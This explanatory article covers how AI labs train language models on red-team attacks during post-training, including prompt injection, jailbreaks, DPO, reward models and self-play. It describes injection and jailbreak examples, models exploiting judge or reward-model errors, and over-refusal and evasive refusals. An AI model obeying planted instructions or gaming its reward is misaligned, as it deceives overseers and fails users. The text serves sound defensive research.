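# Red-teaming as a stage of post-training: how AI labs combine training on attacks with preference optimisation

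## Background: post-training, preferences and attacks

Red-teaming means attacking an AI model to find inputs that make it misbehave. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, it began as a check that developers ran before release. AI labs now also run it during training, and train the model on the attacks that worked. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has done this for each production model since GPT-5.2, using attacks that another model wrote.

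Labs train models on attacks during post-training, which is all the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. This training is meant to make the model useful, safe and able to act. The model also learns to follow instructions and give better answers in the same process, so training on attacks can change how well it does other tasks.

### The stages of post-training

Post-training starts from a base model, a network that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert illustrates this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, John McCain and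 the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. People, or stronger models, write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model trains on these demonstrations with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic recipe, which produced InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to label data, and the demonstration set covered about 13,000 prompts. This training teaches the format of question and answer, but it cannot show the model what to avoid, because the model learns to imitate every example.

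Preference optimisation fills that gap by training a model to favour the better of two responses. For InstructGPT, the contractors ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and estimates, as a single number, how much a labeller would like the response. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm adjusted the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues add that these steps can be repeated, using new comparisons of the current model's outputs to train a new reward model. However, the reward model only approximates what people want,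 and Lambert warns that training too hard against it leads to over-optimisation, in which the scores keep rising but the responses stop improving.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains a model on preferences without a reward model. Given a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. It uses a simple cross-entropy loss, like those used to train classifiers, instead of reinforcement learning. The drawback is that developers usually fix the pairs before training starts, whereas reinforcement learning scores responses the model writes during training.

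The newest stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcome a program or a grader can check. Mathematics problems with known answers and code that has to pass a set of tests can be scored without a model of human preferences. *WildTrace* (2026) describes one widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, which samples several responses to the same question and credits each according to how its reward compares with the rest of the group.

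When no exact check exists, developers use a judge model. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), judges scored responses from 0 to 9, and the scores served as the reward. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) found evidence that the judge need not be expensive. They trained small models on medical, legal and financial tasks. Low-cost judges cut the estimated grading bill by about 99%, and the models trained with them scored on average 1 to 3 points lower than those trained with the best judge. The finding is relevant to attacks because a program can rarely decide whether a response is harmful, so a judge has to. However, results from medical, legal and financial tasks may not carry over to attacks.

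The Allen Institute for AI trained the 7-billion-parameter Instruct version of its open model Olmo 3 on about 2.2 million demonstrations, then about 260,000 preference pairs, then about 105,000 reinforcement-learning prompts, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the reasoning version improved at every stage. This order is a convention, though, and recent systems increasingly mix the methods, according to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026). The Olmo team also trained variants by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

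Reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computing power used in training. Lambert puts post-training at only about 5% of the total for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, and expects the share to keep rising. Late that year, the reinforcement-learning stage of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B ran for four weeks on 200 GPUs.

### Testing a model and training it

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, was an early demonstration that one language model could attack another. The attacker wrote half a million questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier flagged offensive replies. About 3.7% of the questions drew an offensive reply, which gave more than 18,000 failures without anyone writing the questions by hand. Reinforcement learning raised the attacker's success rate above 40%, but by then 78%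 of its questions contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible worked so well. Researchers call this narrowing to a few tricks mode collapse.

All of this tested the chatbot without changing it. In 2022, Perez and colleagues proposed fixes only as future work. They suggested removing bad examples from the training data, blocking certain phrases, or training the chatbot on the questions it had failed. They also suggested training the attacker and target together, so that the process would repeatedly find and fix failures.

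*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between testing a model and hardening it, using attackers trained by reinforcement learning. Researchers who only want to test a model discard the attacks produced during the attacker's training and report how the trained attacker does on new tasks. Red-teaming becomes a stage of post-training only when developers use the attacks to harden the model. They keep every attack that worked during the attacker's training, together with the task it disrupted, and train the model on the collection.

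Training on attacks also changes what counts as a good attacker. A single trick that always works is enough to prove a flaw in a test, but He and colleagues argue that training on thousands of rewordings of that trick may repair only that one flaw. A lab can use the same attacker for testing and training, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red, but it then has to hold some attacks back from training for the test results to be meaningful.

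### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an attack in which the user tries to obtain content that the developer has trained the model to refuse. For example, a user who wants a rude limerick about a neighbour from a chatbot trained not to mock private individuals might present the request as a line for a character in a play.

Whether an instruction is a prompt injection depends on the authority of its source. A deployed model receives text from several sources, which developers rank in what Wallace and colleagues call an instruction hierarchy: system messages first, then the developer who built the application, then the user, then the output of tools, such as web pages. In a direct prompt injection, a user tries to override a source of higher rank. For example, a museum's assistant has instructions to discuss only the museum, and a visitor types that the museum has lifted the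 restriction and asks for a pancake recipe. The recipe is harmless, but the message is an attack because it tries to set aside the museum's rule.

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the model reads while it works. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise a restaurant's reviews, one of which tells any AI reading it to reply with a poem about penguins instead. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), an early paper on the problem, demonstrated such attacks on real systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. Its central point was that an attacker can reach users remotely, through whatever the application retrieves. The attacker can do much more harm if the agent can send e-mail or run code.

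A model can respond adequately to a jailbreak by refusing or by giving a safe completion, which provides only the harmless part of the help, because only the attacker is denied what they wanted. Refusal fails against an indirect injection because the user who made the request is innocent. If an agent stops at the penguin line, it has resisted the attack, but the user still has no summary. The agent can't discard the page either, because the user wants the other reviews on it. It must ignore the planted text, keep using the text around it and finish the job. Wallace and colleagues and He and colleagues both set this standard. Direct injections require some of the same discrimination. The museum's assistant, for example, should decline the pancake request and still tell the visitor when the museum closes.

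### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Its standard formulation comes from image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes to its pixels too small for a person to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence as a min-max problem:

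$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Bigr]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over labelled images drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$. The attacker may add any change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\mathcal{S}$, and the loss $L$ grows as the model's answer gets worse. The expression reads from the inside out. For each image, the attacker looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The defender then chooses the parameters that minimise the average of this worst-case loss.

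For images, the inner search is manageable. Pixel values are continuous, so the gradient of the loss shows which way to change each pixel, and the attacker can take many small steps in that direction without leaving $\mathcal{S}$. Mądry and colleagues started this search from 100,000 random points around a test image and ended each time at nearly the same loss, which suggests that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Training on the resulting attacks produced a classifier of handwritten digits that kept more than 89% accuracy against their strongest attacks, and a classifier of small colour photographs that kept 46%. The formulation is appealing because it guarantees that no permitted attack can do much harm if the inner maximum really is small.

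*Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) describes two ways that text makes the search harder. There is no obvious measure of distance between two sentences, so it is unclear what a "small" change would be. Words are also discrete, with nothing a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog", so the attacker has no gradient to follow from one input to the next. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Position* that harm has no formula. An automated attacker therefore has to maximise some stand-in for it, and even then the search comes close to random guessing.

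The aim itself also changes. An image classifier should keep its label when the input changes slightly, while a language model should produce safe output whatever the prompt, as Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, put it. In notation that suits this aim, $c$ is a conversation or task, $a$ is anything the attacker could write in the place open to them, and $L$ measures the harm done or the task left unfinished:

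$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{c\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} L(\theta,\,c,\,a)\right]$$

Nobody can search all of $\mathcal{A}$, so every method of training on attacks approximates the inner maximum. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) relied on people, who could write attacks of any form. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux and Günnemann (2024) instead attacked the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts its tokens. Embeddings are continuous, so gradients can again guide the search. This takes orders of magnitude less compute than searching through text at every training step, and the resulting robustness carried over to some attacks in ordinary text. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) still gives the compute needed to search through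 text as the reason for working with embeddings.

A trained attacker model is another approximation, and it searches in natural language. When Rando and colleagues wrote their paper, human attackers still outperformed automated ones. GPT-Red has since outperformed human red-teamers on indirect injection scenarios from a public competition.

The guarantee no longer holds when the search is approximate. A model can have a low loss on every attack in its training set and still have a high loss on an untried one. Hu and colleagues point to models that resist elaborate, computer-optimised attacks but comply when someone translates or rewords the same request. They attribute this to poor coverage, because the training algorithms search intensively near their starting prompts, and a fixed set of prompts leaves most of language unexplored.

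### Attack success rate and over-refusal

Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which an attack achieves its goal. Wallace and colleagues report an average over attempts in one comparison and the share of cases with at least one successful attempt in another. If every case gets the same number of attempts, the per-case rate is always at least as high as the per-attempt rate.

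Over-refusal means refusing or abandoning a legitimate task because it looks dangerous. A related measure, benign utility, is the share of tasks without attacks that an agent completes.

The attack success rate and the over-refusal rate have to be read together, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, and one that obeys everything never over-refuses. A low attack success rate may also just mean that the attacker was weak. He and colleagues found a less extreme trade-off between security and usefulness when they trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on the same collection of injections by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning. Against the most successful of three unfamiliar attacks, the attack success rate was 15% after fine-tuning and 25% after reinforcement learning, a difference of four cases out of 40. But the fine-tuned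 model completed only 15 of 97 clean tasks, compared with 29 after reinforcement learning and 39 for the original model. He and colleagues think fine-tuning probably pushed the model towards refusing or breaking off whenever harmless text sounded like a command, though a general loss of skill would also lower the count.

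## How a successful attack becomes training data

Suppose the agent summarising restaurant reviews obeys the planted line and writes the poem about penguins. The developer now has a record of a successful indirect prompt injection: the user's request, the page with the planted line, and the hijacked response. To train on this record, the developer must add a response to imitate, a comparison between responses, or a score. The developer can do this in four ways, and can use several in one pipeline.

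| Route | What the developer adds | What training does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A good response to the same page | Makes the model more likely to write that response |
| Preference pair | A good response, marked as better than the hijacked one | Makes the good response more likely relative to the hijacked one |
| Reward-model label | The same comparison, given to the reward model | Corrects the scores that later steer the model |
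| Reinforcement-learning task | A check on whether the model resisted the attack and finished the job | Makes the model's own successful attempts more likely |

A jailbreak can take the same routes, with a refusal or a safe completion as the good response.

### Demonstrations

Someone has to supply the good response. He and colleagues get it from the model itself. They run the original model on the clean page, keep a run that finishes the user's task, and then train the model to take the same actions when the planted line is present. Write $x$ for the request together with the attacked page, $y_w$ for the good response, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to a response $y$. The loss for one example is then

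$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{demo}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

This loss has no term for the poem. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), which presents a defence against prompt injection, explains why the omission matters more for a language model than for an image classifier. A classifier chooses among a few labels, so any probability it adds to the right label must come from the wrong ones. A language model spreads its probability over a vast number of possible responses, so one summary can become more likely at the expense of other summaries while the poem stays about as likely as before.

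Another weakness, according to He and colleagues, is that the model learns from a recorded run, so it gets no feedback on the mistakes it makes when it writes its own response to the attacked page.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

The developer adds the attack to the training data as a preference pair, storing the attacked page $x$ with the summary $y_w$ as the chosen response and the poem $y_l$ as the rejected one. For jailbreaks, *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) describes the usual pair as an appropriate refusal and a response with the harmful content.

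Preference pairs from prompt injections are easy to label. SecAlign needed no human judgements, because the better response is the one that follows the user and ignores the planted text. Harmful content is harder to grade. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) samples several responses to each prompt, has a judge model score how harmful each one is, and keeps a pair only if the two scores differ by more than a set threshold.

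DPO compares the model in training with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. Write $\Delta_w$ for the change in the chosen response's log-probability,

$$\Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$$

and $\Delta_l$ for the same change in the rejected response. For a single pair, the DPO loss is then

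$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\bigr)$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer sets.

At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so both changes are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. Suppose that after some training the summary's natural log-probability is 2 higher than under the reference model and the poem's is 3 lower. The summary is then about 7.4 times as likely as it was, and the poem about a twentieth as likely. The difference between the two changes is $2 - (-3) = 5$. With $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.5, $\sigma(0.5)$ is 0.622, and the loss has fallen to 0.474.

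The pair also has less influence on the model than before. Its gradient is weighted by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which has dropped from 0.5 to 0.378, so training concentrates on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports that a simpler version without this weight could cause the model's output to degenerate.

### What the DPO loss leaves free

The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the summary becomes 8 nats more likely and the poem becomes 3 nats more likely, the difference is also 5 and the loss is also 0.474. The result is the same if the summary becomes 1 nat less likely and the poem becomes 6 nats less likely, even though the summary, which is the right answer, has lost almost two thirds of its original probability.

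Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, explain how this happens. Let $s_w$ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, the direction in which the parameters must move to make that response more likely, and $s_l$ the same for the rejected response. DPO moves the parameters along $s_w$ and against $s_l$ with equal weight. The log-probability of the chosen response therefore changes at a rate proportional to

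$$\lVert s_w\rVert^2 - \langle s_w, s_l\rangle$$

The first term raises the log-probability of the chosen response. The second usually lowers it, because the two gradients usually point in partly the same direction, so making the rejected response less likely also makes the chosen one less likely. For example, if $s_w$ has length 2, $s_l$ has length 4 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, the first term adds 4 and the second subtracts 6.4. The chosen response loses 2.4 units of log-probability while the rejected one loses 9.6, so the margin between them still grows.

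The lost probability has to go to other responses, and the loss function does not determine which ones. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called this effect likelihood displacement and showed that it can undo the purpose of the training. In small experiments, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often made "Yes" much more likely. They then used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, building the preference pairs from the models' own responses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 74.4% of the training prompts before this training and 33.4% afterwards. Both models were already fairly safe, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered the probability of similar refusals, and some of that probability went to compliant responses.

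Razin and colleagues remedied this by keeping only the 5% of pairs whose responses differed most in the model's internal representations, and refusals rose. Adding a demonstration loss on the chosen response also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. By this account, the summary and the poem make a safe pair because they have little in common. A hijacked response that gives the whole summary and then adds a line about penguins would be riskier, since most of its text matches the chosen response.

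Researchers are still working on the problem. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven earlier papers that report DPO driving the probability of both responses towards zero. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reviews fixes, including one that stops the chosen response from becoming less likely and another that limits the influence of the rejected response.

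Changing $\beta$ is not a reliable fix. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) varied it on Llama 3.1. At 0.01, DPO's output became so poor that the attack success rate no longer indicated how safe the model was. Other values did not predictably control how far the model moved from the reference model.

DPO also scores each response as a whole. Hu, Datla and colleagues examined a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In about 15% of its failures, sound reasoning led to an unsafe answer or faulty reasoning led to a safe one. A single preference between whole responses doesn't show which part to correct, so they weight the reasoning and the answer separately.

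### Labels for the reward model

The same comparison can train a reward model instead. If $r(x,y)$ is its score for a response, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = -\log\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\bigr)$$

Suppose the reward model gave the summary 0.7 and the poem 1.2. The difference is −0.5 and the loss is 0.974. If training moves the scores to 1.5 and 0.5, the loss falls to 0.313. The agent changes only in the next run of reinforcement learning, when it writes new responses and the corrected reward model scores them.

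This indirect method can help, because one correction may change the reward model's scores for many similar responses to many prompts. But it helps only if the reward model was wrong. If it already scored the poem far below the summary, the agent failed for another reason. Perhaps the agent's reinforcement learning never included a page with planted instructions, in which case a new label would change little.

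Developers can also attack reward models directly. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trained an attacker to write responses that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored poorly. Leading reward models gave high scores to text without punctuation or with random words in the middle. The researchers paired about 1,000 such responses, as the rejected ones, with ordinary responses to the same prompts, added the pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Reinforcement learning with the resulting reward model could run for three times as many steps before the chat model began to exploit the reward model's errors. These attacks expose flaws in scoring, and a reward model that withstands them does not by itself make a chat model resistant to jailbreaks.

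### Reinforcement-learning tasks

On this route the developer keeps the attacked page as a task and lets the model write its own responses. No reference response is necessary, only a check. Let $u$ be 1 if the model finishes the user's task and 0 otherwise, and let $a$ be 1 if the attack achieves its goal and 0 otherwise. He and colleagues use the reward

$$r = u\,(1-a)$$

which is 1 only for a summary without a poem. On clean pages the reward is simply $u$.

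Group relative policy optimisation then compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts and two earn the reward. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets a credit of $(1-0.25)/0.43 \approx 1.7$ and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the two successful attempts more likely and the other six less likely. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the task contributes nothing to training. An attack is therefore most useful when the model resists it only some of the time.

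Wallace and colleagues contrast reinforcement learning with demonstrations, which teach a model a general tendency towards good behaviour but require someone to write every response in full. Reinforcement learning needs only the malicious prompt and a way to score the model's response, but it depends on the quality of that score. If a judge model does the scoring, the model being trained may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

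### Mixing attacks with harmless data

A model trained only on jailbreaks can get a perfect score by refusing everything. Developers therefore mix attacks with ordinary helpfulness data, such as coding tasks and everyday questions. Without this data, nothing in the training penalises the model for losing skills or refusing ordinary requests. He et al. add tasks without attacks during both fine-tuning on demonstrations and reinforcement learning. Hu, Datla et al. also combine safety examples with general-purpose instructions.

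Few everyday requests resemble attacks, so a model trained on attacks and ordinary data can still learn to refuse harmless requests that look like attacks. If a training set has 1,000 harmful requests that all contain the word "kill" and 9,000 ordinary requests that do not, a model can get all 10,000 right by refusing every request that contains the word. After release, that model will also refuse to explain how to kill (stop) a Linux process. Adding 1,000 harmless requests that contain the word makes this rule fail on every one of them, so the model has to take account of what the user is asking for.

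Agents need the equivalent for injections. A page can contain harmless commands, such as a restaurant review that tells diners to ask for the table by the window. If pages in the training data contain commands only as part of attacks, an agent can learn to distrust any page that contains a command.

Developers can write such borderline prompts by hand or have an attacker produce them. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGame, a method developed at Meta that starts from both harmful and harmless requests. The attacker must reword each request without changing its meaning. It earns a reward if the defender complies with a disguised harmful request or deflects a harmless one that now looks dangerous. A judge rejects rewrites that change the meaning, since otherwise the attacker could earn a reward by turning a harmless request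 into a harmful one.

Cherednichenko and Klypa note that users may prefer a response with harmful content, so preference data about helpfulness alone can reward the behaviour that a jailbreak tries to produce.

Mixing in clean tasks does not guarantee a good balance. The Llama model that He and colleagues fine-tuned on such a mix completed fewer than half as many clean tasks as the original. The training objective matters as well. Cherednichenko and Klypa trained models from eight open families on ordinary instructions and then on the same set of safety preferences. DPO made the models much safer, but also made them refuse more harmless prompts and give worse answers. IPO, a variant that aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, caused little over-refusal but made the models only slightly safer. Cherednichenko and Klypa's own method, Suan, did best overall, though they tuned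 its settings and ran the other methods at their defaults.

### One combined reward or separate ones

Helpfulness and safety can pull a response in different directions, and developers have to decide where to weigh them against each other. The simplest way is to combine them in one number,

$$R = r_{\text{help}} - \lambda\, c$$

where $c$ is a score for harm and $\lambda$ sets its price. Suppose a detailed answer scores 9 for helpfulness and 3 for harm, while a safe completion scores 5 and 0. At $\lambda = 1$ the detailed answer wins by 6 to 5. At $\lambda = 2$ the safe completion wins by 5 to 3. A higher price also magnifies the judge's errors, however. If the judge gives a useful answer about Linux processes 6 for helpfulness and, mistakenly, 3.5 for harm, that answer scores −1 at $\lambda = 2$ and loses to a refusal that scores 0.

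The alternative is to keep the scores separate and treat safety as a limit. Cherednichenko and Klypa describe an earlier method, Safe-RLHF, that trains a cost model for safety alongside the reward model for helpfulness and constrains training so that unsafe responses become unlikely. Under a strict limit, no amount of helpfulness can make up for harm. SafeDPO, an adaptation of DPO, gives safety a similar priority by editing the data. If people preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, it swaps the labels, and if both responses are unsafe, it discards the pair. Both methods depend on the safety judgements being correct.

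For an injection, the developer scores whether the agent finished the task and whether it resisted the attack. The developer can multiply the two scores, as He and colleagues do, or add them.

| Agent's output | Task finished | Attack resisted | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Summary and poem | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stops without answering | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Poem only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

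The product gives an agent no credit for giving up, which is what the user would want. But it also scores both an agent that obeyed the planted instruction and one that ignored it and then gave up as zero, although the two need different corrections. He et al. suggest that this may be one reason why agents trained with such a reward still lose some of their usefulness. The sum separates these two cases, but it also rewards the agent for giving up.

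Separate scores can preserve more of this information if the algorithm compares each one across the group of attempts before adding them. He and colleagues train their attacker this way, with separate rewards for success, format and novelty. They explain that without the separate comparison, rewards that vary a lot can outweigh those that vary less, and different combinations of rewards can produce the same total.

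Paulus and colleagues avoid the sum by choosing the criterion according to the type of request. Their judge prefers the response that complies better if the request is harmless, and the one that deflects better if it is harmful. This works because they know the type of every request in advance. The method would be harder to apply to real users' conversations, where the type is often uncertain.

### One batch, repeated rounds or simultaneous training

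In the min-max problem behind adversarial training, the worst attack depends on the model's current parameters, which change with every training step. Developers can choose how often to search for the new worst attack.

The schedule that takes the fewest resources uses a single batch. Developers attack a frozen model, collect the attacks that succeed and train on them once. PIPETTE works this way, with an attacker that keeps learning and a target that remains the original model. Developers can inspect a stored batch, remove invalid attacks and compare several training methods on the same data. However, every attack in the batch succeeded against the original model, which changes as soon as training begins.

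Models can also overfit to a fixed set of attacks. Wallace and colleagues warn that models quickly adapt to the particular attack patterns in such a set and remain vulnerable to attackers who change their approach. If every attack in the set tells the agent that its task is already complete, the agent can resist them all by disregarding claims of completion. The loss does not favour the broader lesson of ignoring any instruction from a web page that the user did not ask the agent to follow.

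He and colleagues found that a larger collection of attacks sometimes produced a weaker defender. An attack also stops providing a training signal once the agent resists it in every attempt, because group relative policy optimisation then gives all the attempts zero credit. This happens even if a slightly different attack would still succeed.

Repeated rounds address this by attacking the updated model and training it on the new successful attacks. Bukharin and colleagues followed this schedule with their reward model and kept the old attacks in the data each time, which helps prevent earlier weaknesses from returning. Paulus and colleagues describe rounds as standard practice but consider them inefficient and potentially unstable, because the attacker and defender each train for a long time against a fixed opponent.

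In simultaneous training, or self-play, attacker and defender both update throughout the same run. When the defender learns to resist one strategy, the attacker stops earning rewards for it and has to find another, so the defender keeps facing attacks near the limit of its ability. AdvGame and GPT-Red both report that this produced more robust defenders than training against a fixed attacker.

Simultaneous training is also the hardest schedule to keep stable. The attacker can settle on one trick, and both models have many chances to exploit the judge. Paulus and colleagues therefore have their judge compare two responses instead of scoring one, because they consider comparisons more reliable. They also generate the training text with slowly moving averages of the two models, which smooths out sudden changes. Some earlier work used a single network as both attacker and defender, but Paulus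 and colleagues train two separate ones because they argue that a network able to write harmful attacks is unlikely to be a safe defender.

Labs can also combine the schedules. OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play and then used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6, a separate production model.

### Why the game is not zero-sum

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The min-max formula describes such a game, because the attacker tries to maximise the same loss function that the defender tries to minimise. It suits an image classifier, which is either right or wrong. It fits less well when the defender also has to be useful, because the defender can then fail in ways that don't benefit the attacker.

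The agent that stops without answering is one such case. The user gets no summary, so the defender gets no reward, but whoever planted the line gets no poem either. A zero-sum rule would still reward the attacker for the defender's failure, as much as if the agent had written the poem. The attacker might then learn to confuse agents instead of hijacking them, and the defender would get little practice against real injections. Paulus and colleagues make the same argument about jailbreaks. Gibberish is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection, so a zero-sum attacker wins by making the defender produce it, even though no real attacker wants it.

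The solution is to give each side its own reward. In AdvGame, the attacker has to make the defender mistake one type of request for the other, so it gets no particular reward for producing gibberish. For indirect injections, Wallace and colleagues reward the attacker for reaching its goal within the rules and the defender for ignoring the injection and finishing the user's task. Some attackers do want to stop an agent from working, and a developer worried about them can make disruption an explicit goal for some attacks instead of counting it as a success in all of them.

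A small maximum in the min-max formula limits the damage from every permitted attack. When the two sides have different rewards, the game offers only an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. Paulus and colleagues show that their game has exactly one equilibrium if each model can adjust its responses to every prompt independently. Real networks cannot do that, because each update to their shared parameters affects responses to many prompts at once, so the proof does not guarantee that training will reach the equilibrium.

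## Technical papers in which labs describe their pipelines

The idea of attacking a system and retraining it on the attacks that worked predates today's chatbots. In 2019, researchers at Facebook asked crowdworkers to get offensive messages past a classifier, then retrained the classifier on the messages it missed. From 2022, AI labs used such attacks in the preference optimisation of general-purpose assistants and published papers describing their methods. People wrote most of the attacks at first, but within about three years models were writing many of them.

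### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic described its early attack data in two papers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) covers the training, and *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) covers the attacks.

The attackers were 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who each chatted with a model and tried to make it say something harmful. At every turn the model generated two responses, and the worker picked the more harmful one and continued from it. This gave the worker two chances per turn to catch a failure and produced a preference pair, in which the response the worker didn't pick counted as the better one.

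Anthropic trained a reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from red-teaming and about 118,000 in which workers had asked for ordinary help and chosen the more helpful response. It then reused the workers' prompts, including the attacks, in reinforcement learning, with the reward model scoring new responses.

Ganguli and colleagues released 38,961 attacks. About 50 workers wrote some 80% of them, so the collection is probably less varied than one would expect from the total number of workers. Anthropic let the workers decide what "harmful" meant. When its researchers labelled a sample of the helpfulness and red-teaming comparisons, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time.

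To see whether the training helped, Ganguli and colleagues had the workers attack four types of model in three sizes, without telling them which one it was. Models trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew, but plain language models and models merely prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless did not. The hardest type to attack at every size wrote 16 responses and showed only those the reward model rated least harmful, though it tended to stay harmless by being evasive.

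That evasiveness was part of a wider conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at judging the other, so a model trained to recognise helpful responses tended to score the more harmful response in a red-teaming pair higher. Early in the project, many of the trained assistants also gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all.

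Bai, Jones and colleagues trace this to how they collected the data. A model can easily learn to say "I can't answer that", which is enough for a very good harmlessness score. Learning to be more helpful is harder, so training had pushed harmlessness too far while helpfulness still had room to improve. The workers had also steered every red-teaming conversation towards the worse response. The data therefore showed the model what to avoid, but included almost no examples of a sophisticated response once a conversation had turned hostile. The researchers wanted a model that acted more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining its objection and perhaps talking the user out of the request.

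They partly remedied this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They also advised other developers to have red-teamers choose the better response. The conflict was less of a problem for larger reward models, which were more accurate on both kinds of data at once and less sensitive to the proportion of each.

### AI feedback in place of human harm labels

Eight months later, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) stopped using human labels for harmfulness in *Constitutional AI*. They kept the crowdworkers' 42,496 attack prompts and added 140,335 that a pretrained model wrote after seeing a few examples. Models then judged the responses, guided by 16 short principles for each phase of training.

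The first phase produced demonstrations. A model trained only to be helpful answered each attack, usually harmfully. The researchers then instructed it to criticise its answer using a randomly chosen principle and to rewrite the answer, and they repeated this several times. In the paper's example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The first answer recommends an app, while the revised one explains that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. Anthropic fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with helpful responses to ordinary prompts.

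In the second phase, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each attack, and another model judged which was less harmful according to one of the principles. These 182,831 AI judgements and 135,296 human judgements about helpfulness were used to train the reward model for reinforcement learning.

For reinforcement learning, the researchers added another 491,142 model-written attack prompts, bringing the total to about 15 model-written prompts for every human-written one. Unlike the attacks in later papers, these came from a model with no training as an attacker, and the pipeline used them whether or not they would have worked.

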